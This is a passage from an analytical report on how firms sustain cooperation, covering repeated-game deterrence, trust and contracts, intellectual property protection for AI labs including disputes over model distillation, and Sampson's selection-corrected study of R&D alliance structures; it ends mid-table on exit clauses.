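A simple model shows when the prospect of future business is enough to deter a partner from cheating. Suppose two firms cooperate in rounds, such as successive research projects. A partner can cheat for a one-time gain *G*, but the other firm will then never work with it again. Let *b* be the value to the partner of each further round, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one.

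The rounds that the partner would lose are worth δ*b* + δ²*b* + δ³*b* and so on, which adds up to δ*b*/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

*G* ≤ δ*b*/(1 − δ)

which is the same as δ ≥ *G*/(*G* + *b*). If cheating would gain the partner 30 and each further round is worth 10, δ must be at least 30/40, or 0.75.

The weight δ reflects both the partner's patience and the chance of another round. If the partner values a guaranteed payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff today, δ is 0.9 times the chance that the relationship continues.

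| Chance of another round | δ | Value of future business | Does cheating for 30 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 90 | No |
| 90% | 0.81 | 42.6 | No |
| 80% | 0.72 | 25.7 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.45 | 8.2 | Yes |

If the relationship has a 10% risk of ending after each round, its future is worth less than half of what it would be otherwise. The partners will still cooperate if the risk is as high as one in six, but not if it is higher.

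One firm may pull so far ahead of the other that the relationship is likely to end. If the leader thinks it will soon have no use for its partner, its δ falls and it may cheat even after years of behaving well. The weaker firm may see this coming and stop sharing first. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if both firms know in advance which round will be the last. Neither has any future business to protect in that round, so both cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start.

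Pulling ahead can also reduce the temptation to cheat, because the leader has less to learn from its partner's secrets. If *G* falls from 30 to 12 while *b* falls from 10 to 4, the required δ stays at 0.75. But if the leader's δ has also dropped to 0.45, it will cheat anyway.

The model assumes that the victim always notices cheating. If the chance of detection is only one half, a partner that cheats once expects to lose half as much, so the required δ rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. Future business is therefore a weaker safeguard against quiet copying of know-how than against missed deliveries, which are easier to detect.

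However, the model leaves out revenge. In Brian Uzzi's study of 23 New York dress firms, one person said that a close business contact who had been cheated would "stay in business just long enough to get even". People who retaliate at their own expense can deter cheating even in the last round, although a company's board may be less willing than a wronged owner to spend money on revenge.

In economics, a relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep for the sake of their future dealings. Gibbons and Henderson (2012) place research on long, productive relationships between firms alongside Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that use a common resource.

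The prospect of future business can add to the restraints that a joint venture places on cheating. In the earlier example with six equal owners, a partner that gained 30 by cheating expected to lose only 15 through its shares and hostage. If it would also lose other business with its partners worth 15, cheating would no longer be profitable. With *b* at 10, a δ of 0.6 is enough. The calculation must leave out the venture's own future profits, because the fall in the value of the partner's shares already includes them. Ownership and hostages thus matter most to partners that expect little further business with one another.

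### How long trust takes to form

Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, asked the same question as the 1995 article but measured trust directly. They surveyed buyers of car components at Ford and Chrysler about two of their largest suppliers. The buyers rated six statements on a seven-point scale, including one that the supplier might take opportunities to profit at their expense. The analysis covers 143 supply relationships.

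Trust did not rise steadily with the number of years the two companies had done business, the number of years the supplier had provided the component, or the number of months the buyer had dealt with the supplier's current representative.

Gulati and Sytch also found that trust began to rise with the length of personal contact only after about 25 months. They suggest that people first test each other and work out what counts as fair behaviour. Their coefficients imply a modest rise in trust after that, of about 0.23 points as contact lengthened from 25 to 50 months, or roughly a quarter of the standard deviation across the sample.

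The exact threshold is doubtful because Gulati and Sytch introduced the idea after their first prediction had failed, then tried different breakpoints over a five-year range, one of which might have fitted by chance. The study also provides little evidence about new relationships, since only nine of the 143 pairs of companies had done business for less than five years. It may have missed the period when companies learn most about each other.

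Other results suggest that trust is partly based on calculation. Buyers consistently trusted a supplier more when they had satisfactory alternatives to it, perhaps because a supplier that is easy to replace has more reason to behave well. But an informal commitment to buy from the supplier in future had no clear effect on trust, although we would expect one under the third explanation. Personal contact also increased trust more when the two companies had similar cultures and procedures.

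Joint membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would be a weak earlier tie between AI labs if they had only attended meetings and endorsed common principles. A lab could gain little by cheating there, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would act when it had more to gain. It would be better evidence if one lab had given another something open to misuse, such as access to an unreleased model or details of an unfixed security flaw, and could later check that the other lab had not misused it. If trust also depends on about two years of personal contact, labs whose safety staff change jobs sooner may have to keep rebuilding it.

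### Trust and written safeguards

If trust replaces formal safeguards, partners should rely less on formal terms as they get to know each other. Kenneth Corts and Jasjit Singh (2004) found a pattern consistent with this in offshore drilling, where oil companies and drillers that worked together more often were less likely to use fixed-price contracts. A fixed price for a finished well rewards speed but makes changes hard to negotiate, while payment by the day lets a dishonest driller work slowly. The prospect of more work could explain the pattern as well as trust could, since a driller that worked slowly would risk losing its next job.

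Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, found the opposite pattern in a survey of firms buying information services. Managers combined more customised contracts with closer cooperation and more information sharing, and the combination helped improve performance. A contract makes expectations clear, while trust and shared norms help with whatever it omits. But managers may take more care over both the contract and the relationship when a deal is important, so the two could rise together even if neither strengthened the other.

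Gulati and Nickerson (2008), in *Interorganizational Trust, Governance Choice, and Exchange Performance*, found that car makers chose less formal arrangements with suppliers they already trusted, and that trust improved performance under whichever arrangement they chose. Trust may therefore make a joint venture unnecessary, but it is still useful to partners that form one.

Partners also learn from experience what to put in a contract. Kyle Mayer and Nicholas Argyres found that firms usually added a clause only after a problem they had not foreseen. Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson found that repeated partners had more detailed contracts in 52 technology development agreements. *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail* (Vanneste and Puranam, 2010) found the same in 971 contracts for information technology bought by small and medium-sized Dutch firms. A simple trust explanation predicts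 shorter contracts between repeated partners, so these results favour learning as the explanation.

The type of clause matters more than the length of the contract. In a study of 436 alliances by Spanish firms, Jeffrey Reuer and Africa Ariño found that repeated partners used fewer coordination clauses, whereas the Dutch firms used more. But they found no significant change in enforcement clauses. If trust replaced legal protection, enforcement clauses should have been among the first that repeated partners dropped. Partners may keep these clauses because they are easy to copy from earlier contracts.

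Safeguards might also prevent trust from forming. In *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, Lumineau (2017) describes a debate between scholars who argue that contracts crowd out trust and others who argue that contracts help it by encouraging partners to cooperate at the start. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, who take the first view, argue that a firm may credit its partner's good behaviour to the contract and so learn nothing about the partner's honesty. In a joint venture, controls that work well may therefore leave each parent unsure, even after five years, whether it could trust the other without them.

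The balance between trust and contracts may depend on what the partners contribute. *Choice and Performance of Governance Mechanisms* (Hoetker and Mellewigt, 2004) studied alliances in German telecommunications in 2001. It compared contractual controls, such as budgets and technical reports, with relational ones, such as joint teams and frequent contact between managers. Contractual controls worked better for physical assets, because partners can specify what a machine must do and a court can order its return. Relational controls worked better for knowledge, but they reduced performance in alliances that depended on physical assets.

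Hoetker and Mellewigt suggest that partners begin with physical assets and add knowledge once they have built the relationships to govern it. Two firms could first share test equipment under an ordinary contract, and show each other unpublished methods only after their engineers had worked together for some time. This lets each firm observe the other while a betrayal would still do little damage. But a partner planning to cheat can behave well through the early stages and wait for the valuable knowledge, so the firms may still need a hostage for the last and most valuable transfer.

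## Legal protection of intellectual property

Partners with no shared history may still be able to rely on a contract if a court would make a cheating partner pay damages. Transaction cost economics therefore predicts that partners will choose contractual alliances over equity joint ventures more often where the law protects knowledge well.

The earlier cost lines can illustrate this if *k* now stands for hazards of every kind, including leaks. A contractual alliance cost 3 + 1.5*k*, and the joint venture was the cheapest structure between *k* = 2 and *k* = 4. Suppose better legal protection lowers the contract's slope to 1.25. The contract then costs less than the joint venture at every *k* below 4, and a merger costs less than either above 4, so there is no range in which the joint venture is cheapest. If weak protection instead raises the slope to 2, the contract is never the cheapest,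 and firms move directly from the market to a joint venture at *k* = 1.5.

### Comparisons between countries

Oxley (1999), in *Institutional environment and the mechanisms of governance*, tested the prediction on firms' choices between equity and contractual alliances under different national systems of intellectual property protection. Joint ventures were more common where protection was less effective, but the characteristics of the project influenced the choice more than national institutions did. According to a summary by García-Canal and colleagues, joint ventures were also more common when an alliance involved R&D, spanned several business functions, or covered several products or technologies. Two firms in a country with excellent patent law may therefore still want a joint venture for a broad research project.

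Hagedoorn, Cloodt and van Kranenburg (2005), in *Intellectual property rights and the governance of international R&D partnerships*, similarly found that firms in international research partnerships preferred joint ventures to contracts where intellectual property protection was less secure. Firms used fewer joint ventures in industries where technology changed faster, perhaps because secrets lose their value sooner there and a joint venture is slow to set up and close.

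Comparisons between countries are weakened by the fact that countries differ in much besides patent law. Hagedoorn and his co-authors acknowledge in a note that taxes, subsidies and government protection might also affect the choice. For example, a government that neglects patents might also require foreign investors to take a local partner, which would make joint ventures common there even if nobody feared leaks.

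Weak protection may also make joint ventures too risky. Leahy and colleagues (2010) cite a 1994 survey by Edwin Mansfield of intellectual property executives at 100 major American firms. Where protection was weak, the executives considered both joint ventures and licences to unrelated firms riskier than a wholly owned subsidiary, and those in research-intensive industries were more worried. The cost lines can represent this effect. If weak law raises the joint venture's slope from 1 to 1.5 and the contract's to 2, all four structures cost 7 at *k* = 2. Firms then trade at arm's length below that point and use full ownership above it. A study that looks only at alliances would miss the firms that avoided them because of weak law.

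Stronger patents can also change how much technology firms transfer. Ivus, Park and Saggi (2011) studied how American multinationals license technology to developing countries. Stronger patent rights make firms rely less on licensing to their own affiliates, but also encourage them to license more technology to affiliates and outsiders alike. Which effect is larger depends on how complex the products are to make. The number of equity arrangements could therefore rise after a patent reform even as their share falls.

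Alexander's *The Effects of Legal, Normative, and Cultural-Cognitive Institutions on Innovation* conflicts most clearly with the prediction. It examines 314 firms' portfolios of technology alliances in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. If equity makes up for weak patents, firms that rely on equity in weak-patent countries should produce more innovation. Alexander measured innovation with patent data, and the results did not support this. But patents are an awkward measure here, because firms have less reason to apply for them where they are hard to enforce.

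### Patent law or good courts

A patent is worth little if its owner cannot enforce it. Suppose a partner would gain *G* by misusing a technology, *q* is the chance that the owner detects the misuse and wins in court, and *L* is what the partner would then have to pay. The law alone deters the partner if

*G* ≤ *qL*

With a gain of 30 and a penalty of 50, the contract is enough when *q* is 0.7, because the expected penalty is 35. If slow or unreliable courts reduce *q* to 0.4, the expected penalty falls to 20, and the partners need shares or a hostage to make up the difference of 10. If the law gives the owner no right over the technology, the penalty *L* is zero, so even reliable courts cannot deter the partner.

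Patent law and courts strengthen each other's effect. Their effects are hard to separate statistically because countries with strong patent laws usually have good courts too. The limited evidence suggests that courts matter more in dealings between independent firms. Sampson found that an index of patent protection lost its significance once she accounted for the quality of courts. American firms' licence income from unrelated foreign firms tends to be higher where enforcement is strong in practice, while their licence income from affiliates tends to be higher where written patent law is strong.

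Alexander found that alliances produced more innovation in countries with highly formal procedures for enforcing contracts, meaning that courts rely heavily on documents and statutes regulate the evidence closely. Germany has such a system, unlike the United States. Formality may make judgments more predictable, but it can also make them slow, so it is only a rough measure of how well courts work.

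### What the law protects in an AI lab

US law protects some of an AI lab's assets much better than others. Judged only by country, American labs would seem able to use contracts, because they have access to capable courts and extensive patent law. The table gives the general legal position for each type of asset.

| Asset | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Unlikely | Doubtful | Yes, while confidential |
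| Training methods | Possible for specific technical advances | Covers the code, not the method | Yes, while confidential |
| Evaluation results | No | Covers the wording of a report, not its findings | Yes, until published |
| Safety techniques | Possible for specific technical advances | Covers the code, not the technique | Yes, until published |
| Answers given to users | No | Doubtful | Not for individual answers |

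Patents would protect a shared method best, because they bind even a competitor that discovers the method independently. However, American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics as such. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied established machine learning methods to new data. A patent also requires the owner to publish the invention, and the owner could not see whether competitors used it in training on their own computers.

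Copyright requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Engineers write the training code and choose the data, but an automatic process sets each weight, so a lab could have trouble claiming the weights as its expression. The same problem affects a model's answers. Copyright doesn't cover ideas or methods, so a partner may read a lab's code and write its own program that does the same thing, unless a contract or trade secret law forbids it.

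Trade secret law is the main protection for most of what a lab would hesitate to show a competitor. To protect the answers its models give to the public, a lab relies largely on its terms of service, the contract customers accept when they open an account.

Safety research is unusual because a lab often wants competitors to adopt its techniques. A method for detecting deception in a model does more good if every lab uses it, and a lab that publishes the method deliberately gives up its secrecy. The lab has more to lose from the disclosure of related material, such as test results that reveal how an unreleased model works.

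### Secrets that a partner received willingly

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American law forbids acquiring it by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation, and using or disclosing it in breach of a duty. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful.

The law protects best against outright theft. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A research partner learns the secret from its owner rather than by theft, so the owner must prove that the partner went beyond what it had permission to do.

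Suppose lab A tells lab B how it filters dangerous material from training data, for use in a joint safety study. A year later, B's commercial model improves in a way that suggests B used the method. A would have to define the secret precisely and show that it was not generally known, that B had agreed to use it only for the study, and that B did use it in its commercial model. B could reply that its own researchers had found the method, which is quite plausible when competitors work on the same problems.

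Much depends on the wording of the agreement. If A explained the method without imposing a duty of confidence, it may have lost the secret altogether. Many technology companies ask for a "residuals" clause, which lets them use whatever their staff remember without consulting documents. Such a clause spares a company from monitoring how its engineers use what they remember, but in a research alliance it could let the company use most of what they learned from its partner.

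Staff who change jobs can also take secrets to a competitor. In many American states, an employer can use a non-compete clause to keep an engineer from working for a competitor for a year or so after leaving. California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, voids nearly all such clauses. Its courts have also rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a judge may block a move because the new job would make the employee use the old employer's secrets. A former employer there must show that misuse has happened or is threatened.

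An engineer from lab B who learns lab A's methods in a joint project may therefore resign and join lab C, which never signed the agreement. The engineer still owes a duty of confidence, and C is liable if it knowingly uses the secret, but A has to discover the misuse first. A non-compete would have kept the engineer out of C while the knowledge was fresh, so A would not have had to detect misuse there during that time.

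A joint venture does little to close this gap. Sumitomo's venture with Read-Rite could stop a parent from recalling an employee, but no employer can stop an employee from resigning. The parents' shares do not help either, because a departing engineer does not own them. California treats restraints between businesses more leniently than restraints on employees, judging the former by whether they harm competition overall. Partners therefore have more room to limit what their companies do than where their staff work.

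### Distillation

Developers can use contract terms to restrict distillation where other legal protection is uncertain. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's bar customers from training competing systems without permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report.

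In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of breaching such terms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies hid behind proxy services known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

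The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The error does not refute the accusation, but a company suing over distillation would have to be more careful about which answers trained which model.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private talks in July, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. They defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

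American threats depend on the same distinction. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that crosses the line into theft. Both governments say they oppose theft, but neither statement settles whether breaking a website's terms counts.

A lab could argue that a customer who lies about its identity to get a model's answers misappropriates a trade secret, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring one. The customer could reply that answers sold to millions of people are not secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court held that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a website could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. It is uncertain whether courts would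 extend this reasoning to a model's answers.

So far, the terms have not stopped determined violators. They give a lab grounds to close an account, but a company using proxies can open another. The agencies recommend three immediate steps, none of which involves a court: detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies' efforts against misuse had had mixed success, partly because strict controls make their products harder to use. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argued that private technical defences will not deter Chinese labs and that the government must act.

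This record probably makes contracts look weaker than they are, because violations attract attention and nobody counts the companies that read the terms and complied. The alleged violators were also hard to identify and mostly beyond the practical reach of American courts, so *q* was close to zero however clear the terms were. A fellow American lab would sign under its own name and have assets that a court could seize.

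A partner would receive material that an ordinary customer has to obtain by deception. In a 2024 paper described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A lab that tested a competitor's model for dangerous behaviour could easily collect more answers than that, with permission. If it later trained on them, the competitor's claim would depend on a clause limiting use of the answers to safety testing, and on training records that the lab holds until a court orders it to produce them.

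## Whether the predicted structure performs better

A partner that cannot rely on the courts has more reason to want a joint venture, but only if the venture would work better than a contract. Most of the evidence so far is about which structure firms choose, and it does not settle how much they gain by choosing the one that transaction cost economics predicts.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

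A test that compares the average results of contracts and joint ventures can give the wrong answer even when the data are perfect. Suppose 100 alliances have low hazards and 100 have high hazards, and 90% of each group choose the structure that suits them better. The outputs below are invented.

| | Output under a contract | Output under a joint venture | Number choosing a contract | Number choosing a joint venture |
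|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | 100 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| High hazard | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 |

The contracts average 94 and the joint ventures 62, but the ventures look worse only because of selection bias. Ninety of the 100 ventures have high hazards, and switching those to contracts would cut their output from 60 to 40, so the averages don't justify switching every venture. Neither structure is better overall, since the 200 alliances would average 70 whether they all used contracts or all used joint ventures.

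Researchers have difficulty comparing partnerships that face the same hazards because partners know things that no database records, such as whether one of them has a reputation for poaching engineers. Scott Masten argued in *Transaction costs, mistakes, and performance* (1993) that any assessment of a governance structure has to account for firms choosing their own arrangements.

A company can enter a foreign market by building a new operation or by buying an existing firm. Earlier studies had found that new operations survived better than acquisitions, and Shaver (1998), in *Accounting for Endogeneity When Assessing Strategy Performance*, found the same in a plain comparison. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Shaver accounted for companies' reasons for choosing one or the other.

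### How the correction works

Shaver used the economist James Heckman's 1979 method. Applied to alliances, it begins with a probit model of the choice, which gives each alliance a score *z* based on its observed features, such as the number of partners. The partners form a joint venture if *z* + *u* is above zero, where *u* represents all the reasons the researcher cannot observe. The model assumes *u* is normally distributed, so the chance of a joint venture is Φ(*z*), the share of that distribution below *z*.

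The researcher then estimates how strong the hidden reasons must have been. Among alliances with the same score that became joint ventures, the average value of *u* is the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. If an alliance had a 90% chance of becoming a joint venture and did so, the ratio is 0.19, because its observed features explain the choice well enough. If it had a 10% chance and still became a joint venture, the ratio is 1.75, which suggests that its partners had strong reasons that are missing from the data. A matching formula gives the average for contracts, where the unobserved reasons favor a contract.

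Finally, the researcher estimates separate equations for the results of contracts and of joint ventures, adding the ratio to each as a variable. The ratio's coefficient measures how the hidden reasons are related to results. With both equations, the researcher can predict how an alliance would have done under the structure it did not choose.

The method works best with an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects the choice of structure but has no other effect on the results. Suppose one country made jointly owned companies cheaper to register. Similar projects on either side of its border would then use different structures for a reason unrelated to their prospects. Without such a variable, the researcher calculates the ratio from the same features that appear in the results equation. The ratio then differs from those features only because its formula is curved, and the shape of the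 curve depends on the assumption that *u* is normally distributed.

Many researchers have used the method without this safeguard. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, reviewed 165 relevant papers in leading strategy and organisation theory journals from 1995 to 2016, and only 54 claimed a valid exclusion restriction. In simulations, the correction without such a restriction was often less reliable than an ordinary regression that ignored selection. The ordinary regression did better when the hidden factors were not normally distributed, which is common in practice.

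The usual two-step procedure was designed for outcomes that follow a linear equation. Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, warn against using it when the researcher analyses a yes-or-no outcome with a second probit. Patent counts do not follow a linear equation either, so researchers who study them have to adapt the method.

### Sampson's choice model

In *The Cost of Misaligned Governance*, Sampson applied an adapted version to 464 R&D alliances that began between 1991 and 1993 in the telecommunications equipment industry. They involved 487 firms from 34 countries. Pooling contracts governed 399 of the alliances, and joint ventures governed the other 65.

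The table shows how features of the project affected the choice in Sampson's fullest model. The last column applies each coefficient to an alliance that would otherwise have a 10% chance of becoming a joint venture. Both kinds of research are compared with moderately ambitious work.

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Chance of a joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two partners | 0.682 | 0.213 | 27% |
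| Research on next-generation technology | 0.668 | 0.240 | 27% |
| New products from existing technology | 0.383 | 0.173 | 18% |
| Joint manufacturing, marketing or supply | 0.272 | 0.168 | 16% |

The first two results fit the theory, since both features make a contract harder to write and monitor. The third does not fit, because firms used joint ventures more often for simple product development, which should be the easiest work to specify, than for moderately ambitious research. Sampson suggests that these product development alliances were complex in other ways, because 51% of them crossed borders, compared with 38% of the most ambitious alliances.

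Differences between the partners' patents had no clear effect, which weakens the evidence for the rise and fall that Sampson's smaller study found among domestic alliances. Sampson also writes that firms with more alliance experience formed fewer joint ventures, but the reported coefficient (−0.001, standard error 0.014) shows no such effect.

### What a poor match cost

Sampson measured results by counting the patents each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. To measure hazard, Sampson used the choice model's estimate of the probability of a joint venture. Under the stricter of two definitions, an alliance had low hazards if this probability was below 40% and high hazards if it was above 60%. The looser definition divided the sample at 50%.

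Sampson then took the median firm among those that had chosen against the theory and predicted its weighted patents under each structure:

| | Contract | Joint venture | Gain from the predicted structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard, stricter definition | 107 | 26 | 307% |
| High hazard, stricter definition | 109 | 113 | 4% |
| Low hazard, looser definition | 107 | 32 | 231% |
| High hazard, looser definition | 111 | 124 | 12% |

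The predicted structure does better in every row, but the size of its advantage varies widely. A firm that used a joint venture for a low-hazard project lost about three quarters of the patents it could have expected under a contract. A firm that used a contract for a high-hazard project lost only between 4% and 10% of the patents it could have expected under a joint venture. Excess bureaucracy therefore reduced patenting far more than excess hazard did.

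This difference is lost in Sampson's summary figures. The paper's introduction gives the average gain from choosing the predicted structure as 138%, while a later table gives 62% under the stricter definition and 61% under the looser one. Sampson does not explain the 138%, but it matches the simple average of the four percentages above. The 62% comes from adding the low-hazard and high-hazard predictions, which gives 107 + 113 = 220 patents for well-matched alliances and 26 + 109 = 135 for badly matched ones. Low-hazard alliances account for 81 of the 85-patent difference. Neither average is a useful guide for partners who know roughly how hazardous their project is.

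Sampson offers several explanations for the imbalance. Firms in hazardous alliances may protect themselves informally, for instance by giving each partner a separate stage of the research. Some may accept the risk of opportunism because a contract lets them decide faster and get to market sooner. Bureaucracy may also harm research more than it harms production or supply.

The results support the theory's ranking of the structures better than its explanation for that ranking. If losses from opportunism grow with the hazard, contracts should produce fewer patents in high-hazard alliances than in low-hazard ones, but they produce about the same number, 107 and 109. Joint ventures should also produce about the same number at any hazard level, because their bureaucratic costs should change little, but they go from 26 patents in low-hazard alliances to 113 in high-hazard ones.

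The selection correction may explain this pattern. A firm with the median value of every variable in Sampson's sample is an experienced firm in a two-partner international alliance that began in 1992. The published coefficients imply about 80 weighted patents for this firm under a contract, with or without the inverse Mills ratio. For a joint venture, they imply about 1,800 without the ratio and about 46 with a ratio of 1.75, the value for an alliance with a 10% chance of becoming a joint venture.

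The estimated loss from excess bureaucracy thus depends almost entirely on one term, whose coefficient in the joint venture equation is −2.085 (standard error 0.723). Firms may have had unmeasured reasons for forming unlikely joint ventures that also led them to patent less, such as wanting a local partner to help them sell equipment abroad. Sampson checked for this by adding a measure of trade barriers, and the results changed little. But the ratio is also highest where the measured hazard is lowest, so the coefficient could reflect real harm from bureaucracy, an unmeasured difference between firms, or a curve that fits the data badly.

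A strong exclusion restriction would help to separate these possibilities, but Sampson doesn't have one. Several variables appear only in the choice model, including the quality of courts and the cultural distance between partners' countries. Both could easily affect patenting directly, since firms have more reason to patent where courts work well, and engineers from different cultures may find it harder to invent together. Sampson reports that adding all these variables to the results equations hardly changes the estimates. But then only the model's functional form identifies the effect, which Wolfolds and Siegel warn about.

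### Three or more partners

Firms in larger groups chose joint ventures more often but patented less in them. In the joint venture equation, the coefficient for having more than two partners is −1.548 (standard error 0.598), which implies 79% fewer weighted patents per firm than in an otherwise identical two-partner venture with the same ratio. Under contracts, having more than two partners made no clear difference to patenting (0.264, standard error 0.252).

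The gap between actual ventures would be smaller than 79%, because a joint venture is more likely in a larger group and its ratio is therefore lower. If a third partner raises the chance of a joint venture from 10% to 27%, the ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.21. This offsets much of the loss, so a venture with three partners would have about a third fewer patents than one with two.

Even a third partner is awkward for the theory, which expects a joint board to help when there are many partners to monitor. Sampson suggests that firms in a large group may do better if each can make more decisions alone. This fits both the property-rights argument that every additional veto weakens the incentive to invest and García-Canal's survey of Spanish joint ventures. However, Li and colleagues found that multilateral alliances lasted longer when they used the structure the theory predicted.

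Sampson's patent count may exaggerate the problem. It includes patents held by each firm's subsidiaries, as listed in a corporate directory. If the directory did not list a joint venture under any of its parents, the count would miss patents the venture held in its own name. Such an omission is more likely when six firms each own a sixth of the venture than when one of two firms owns most of it.

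Few of the alliances were as large as a group of all the frontier AI labs would be. Of the alliances, 82% had two members, and only 5.5%, or about 25, had between five and twelve. The result is a reason to doubt that a joint venture with many partners is good for research, but it does not show that a contract between the same firms would do better. That comparison would again depend on the inverse Mills ratio.

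### Patents and hazards as measures

A firm's patent count is an indirect measure of what one alliance achieved, because some firms in the sample took part in as many as 62 alliances and most large firms also did their own research. Sampson considered counting only the patents related to each alliance but judged that choosing them would be too arbitrary, and instead controlled for each firm's earlier patenting. The measure is still very noisy. The weighted count averages 462 per firm with a standard deviation of 975, so a predicted difference of 4 patents between contracts and joint ventures in high-hazard alliances is negligible.

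Four years may also be too short to judge the most ambitious work. Joint ventures aimed at next-generation technology had significantly fewer patents than those with more modest aims, whereas contracts showed no clear difference. Sampson notes that such ventures may produce results later. If so, the study overstates the harm bureaucracy does to the research that partners find hardest to put in a contract. Patents would be an even worse measure of safety research, which labs often publish so that others can use it.

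The measure of hazard is partly circular. Sampson treats an alliance as hazardous if firms with similar alliances tended to form joint ventures, which assumes that most of them did so because of hazards. But firms also form joint ventures for other reasons, such as a government's insistence on a local partner, and the model would count those reasons as hazards too. The model also rates simple product development as more hazardous than moderately ambitious research, which is hard to believe.

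The choice model also reliably identifies few high-hazard alliances. It classifies 86% of alliances correctly, which is also the share that used contracts, so about half of the alliances it gave a better than even chance of being joint ventures were contracts. Sampson does not report the size of this group, although the finding that excess hazard does little harm to performance depends on it.

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been sensible decisions. Mayer and Salomon (2006) argue that a firm should consider its technological capabilities as well as contractual hazards when choosing a form of governance. A firm that understands its partner's technology well may be able to judge the partner's work without a joint board, so a contract that looks too weak for the average firm could suit this one. If many of the firms that Sampson classes as badly matched were like this, using a contract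 for a hazardous project harms the average firm's performance more than Sampson estimates.

Firms can also correct a mistake after signing. *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* found that they were more likely to alter a contract when their strategy changed. Sampson's database records only the structure each alliance started with. A joint venture replaced by a contract after a year would still count as a joint venture, making the difference between the two structures look smaller than it was.

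### Evidence from other decisions

Studies of other choices also find that performance depends more on whether a structure suits the transaction than on the structure itself. Leiblein, Reuer and Dalsace (2002), in *Do make or buy decisions matter?*, examined whether semiconductor firms made better chips when they outsourced production. Standard models suggested that they did. Once the models accounted for the features of each firm and transaction, neither outsourcing nor in-house production was better in itself. Performance depended on whether the choice matched the contractual hazards.

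In a study of 176 companies, outsourcing hurt a chip's performance when production needed the latest process technology or a lot of customisation, and when future demand was very uncertain (Ohio State University, *Outsourcing Strategy Affects Performance, According To Study Of Semiconductor Industry*, 2002). Under these conditions, a supplier is hard to replace or has more bargaining power in renegotiation. The performance of a particular chip is also much more closely tied to the outsourcing decision than a whole firm's patents are. But the study compared contracts with full ownership, so its results don't show how a joint venture would have performed.

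Castañer, Mulotte and colleagues (2014), in *Governance mode vs. governance fit?*, likewise measured results project by project, using aircraft developed between 1942 and 2000. Jointly developed aircraft sold more units than those developed by a single firm, but took longer to reach the market. Firms whose choice between joint and solo development suited their resources and the project's demands sold more and finished sooner.

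This supports the general idea of matching, but fit here means having the right resources for the job. A manufacturer that lacked the money or skills to build an airliner alone would benefit from a partner even if nobody cheated. The slower development of joint aircraft is consistent with Sampson's view that shared decisions take time. However, the study compares working together with working alone, so any collaboration, including one under a contract, could cause the delay.

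## Exit, buyout and dissolution terms

Partners need a way out if they chose the wrong structure or their plans change, and the exit terms affect how they behave while they are still working together. A parent that can withdraw its money and staff at a month's notice has committed nothing it would lose by cheating its partner, while one that cannot leave at all has to put up with whatever its partner does.

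Suppose a parent's half of a joint venture is worth 50 to it, and the agreement pays it 35 if it leaves. The parent would lose 15 by leaving, and that potential loss acts as a hostage that binds it to the venture. But it also lets the partner exploit the parent, for example by steering the research towards the partner's own products, because the parent does better to stay until its half is worth less than 35. The hostage and the parent's exposure to exploitation are therefore both 15. Both would fall to zero if the payment were 50, and rise to 50 if there were no payment.

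Partners can ease this trade-off by making the payment depend on why a parent leaves. For example, a departing parent might receive 50 if it leaves because the other parent broke its promises, but 20 if it broke its own. Someone would then have to determine who was at fault, which is often hard in research.

### The main clauses

A lock-up bars the owners from selling their shares or withdrawing for a set period, usually at the start of the venture. Other clauses govern what happens when an owner wants to sell.

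| Clause | What it lets an owner do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
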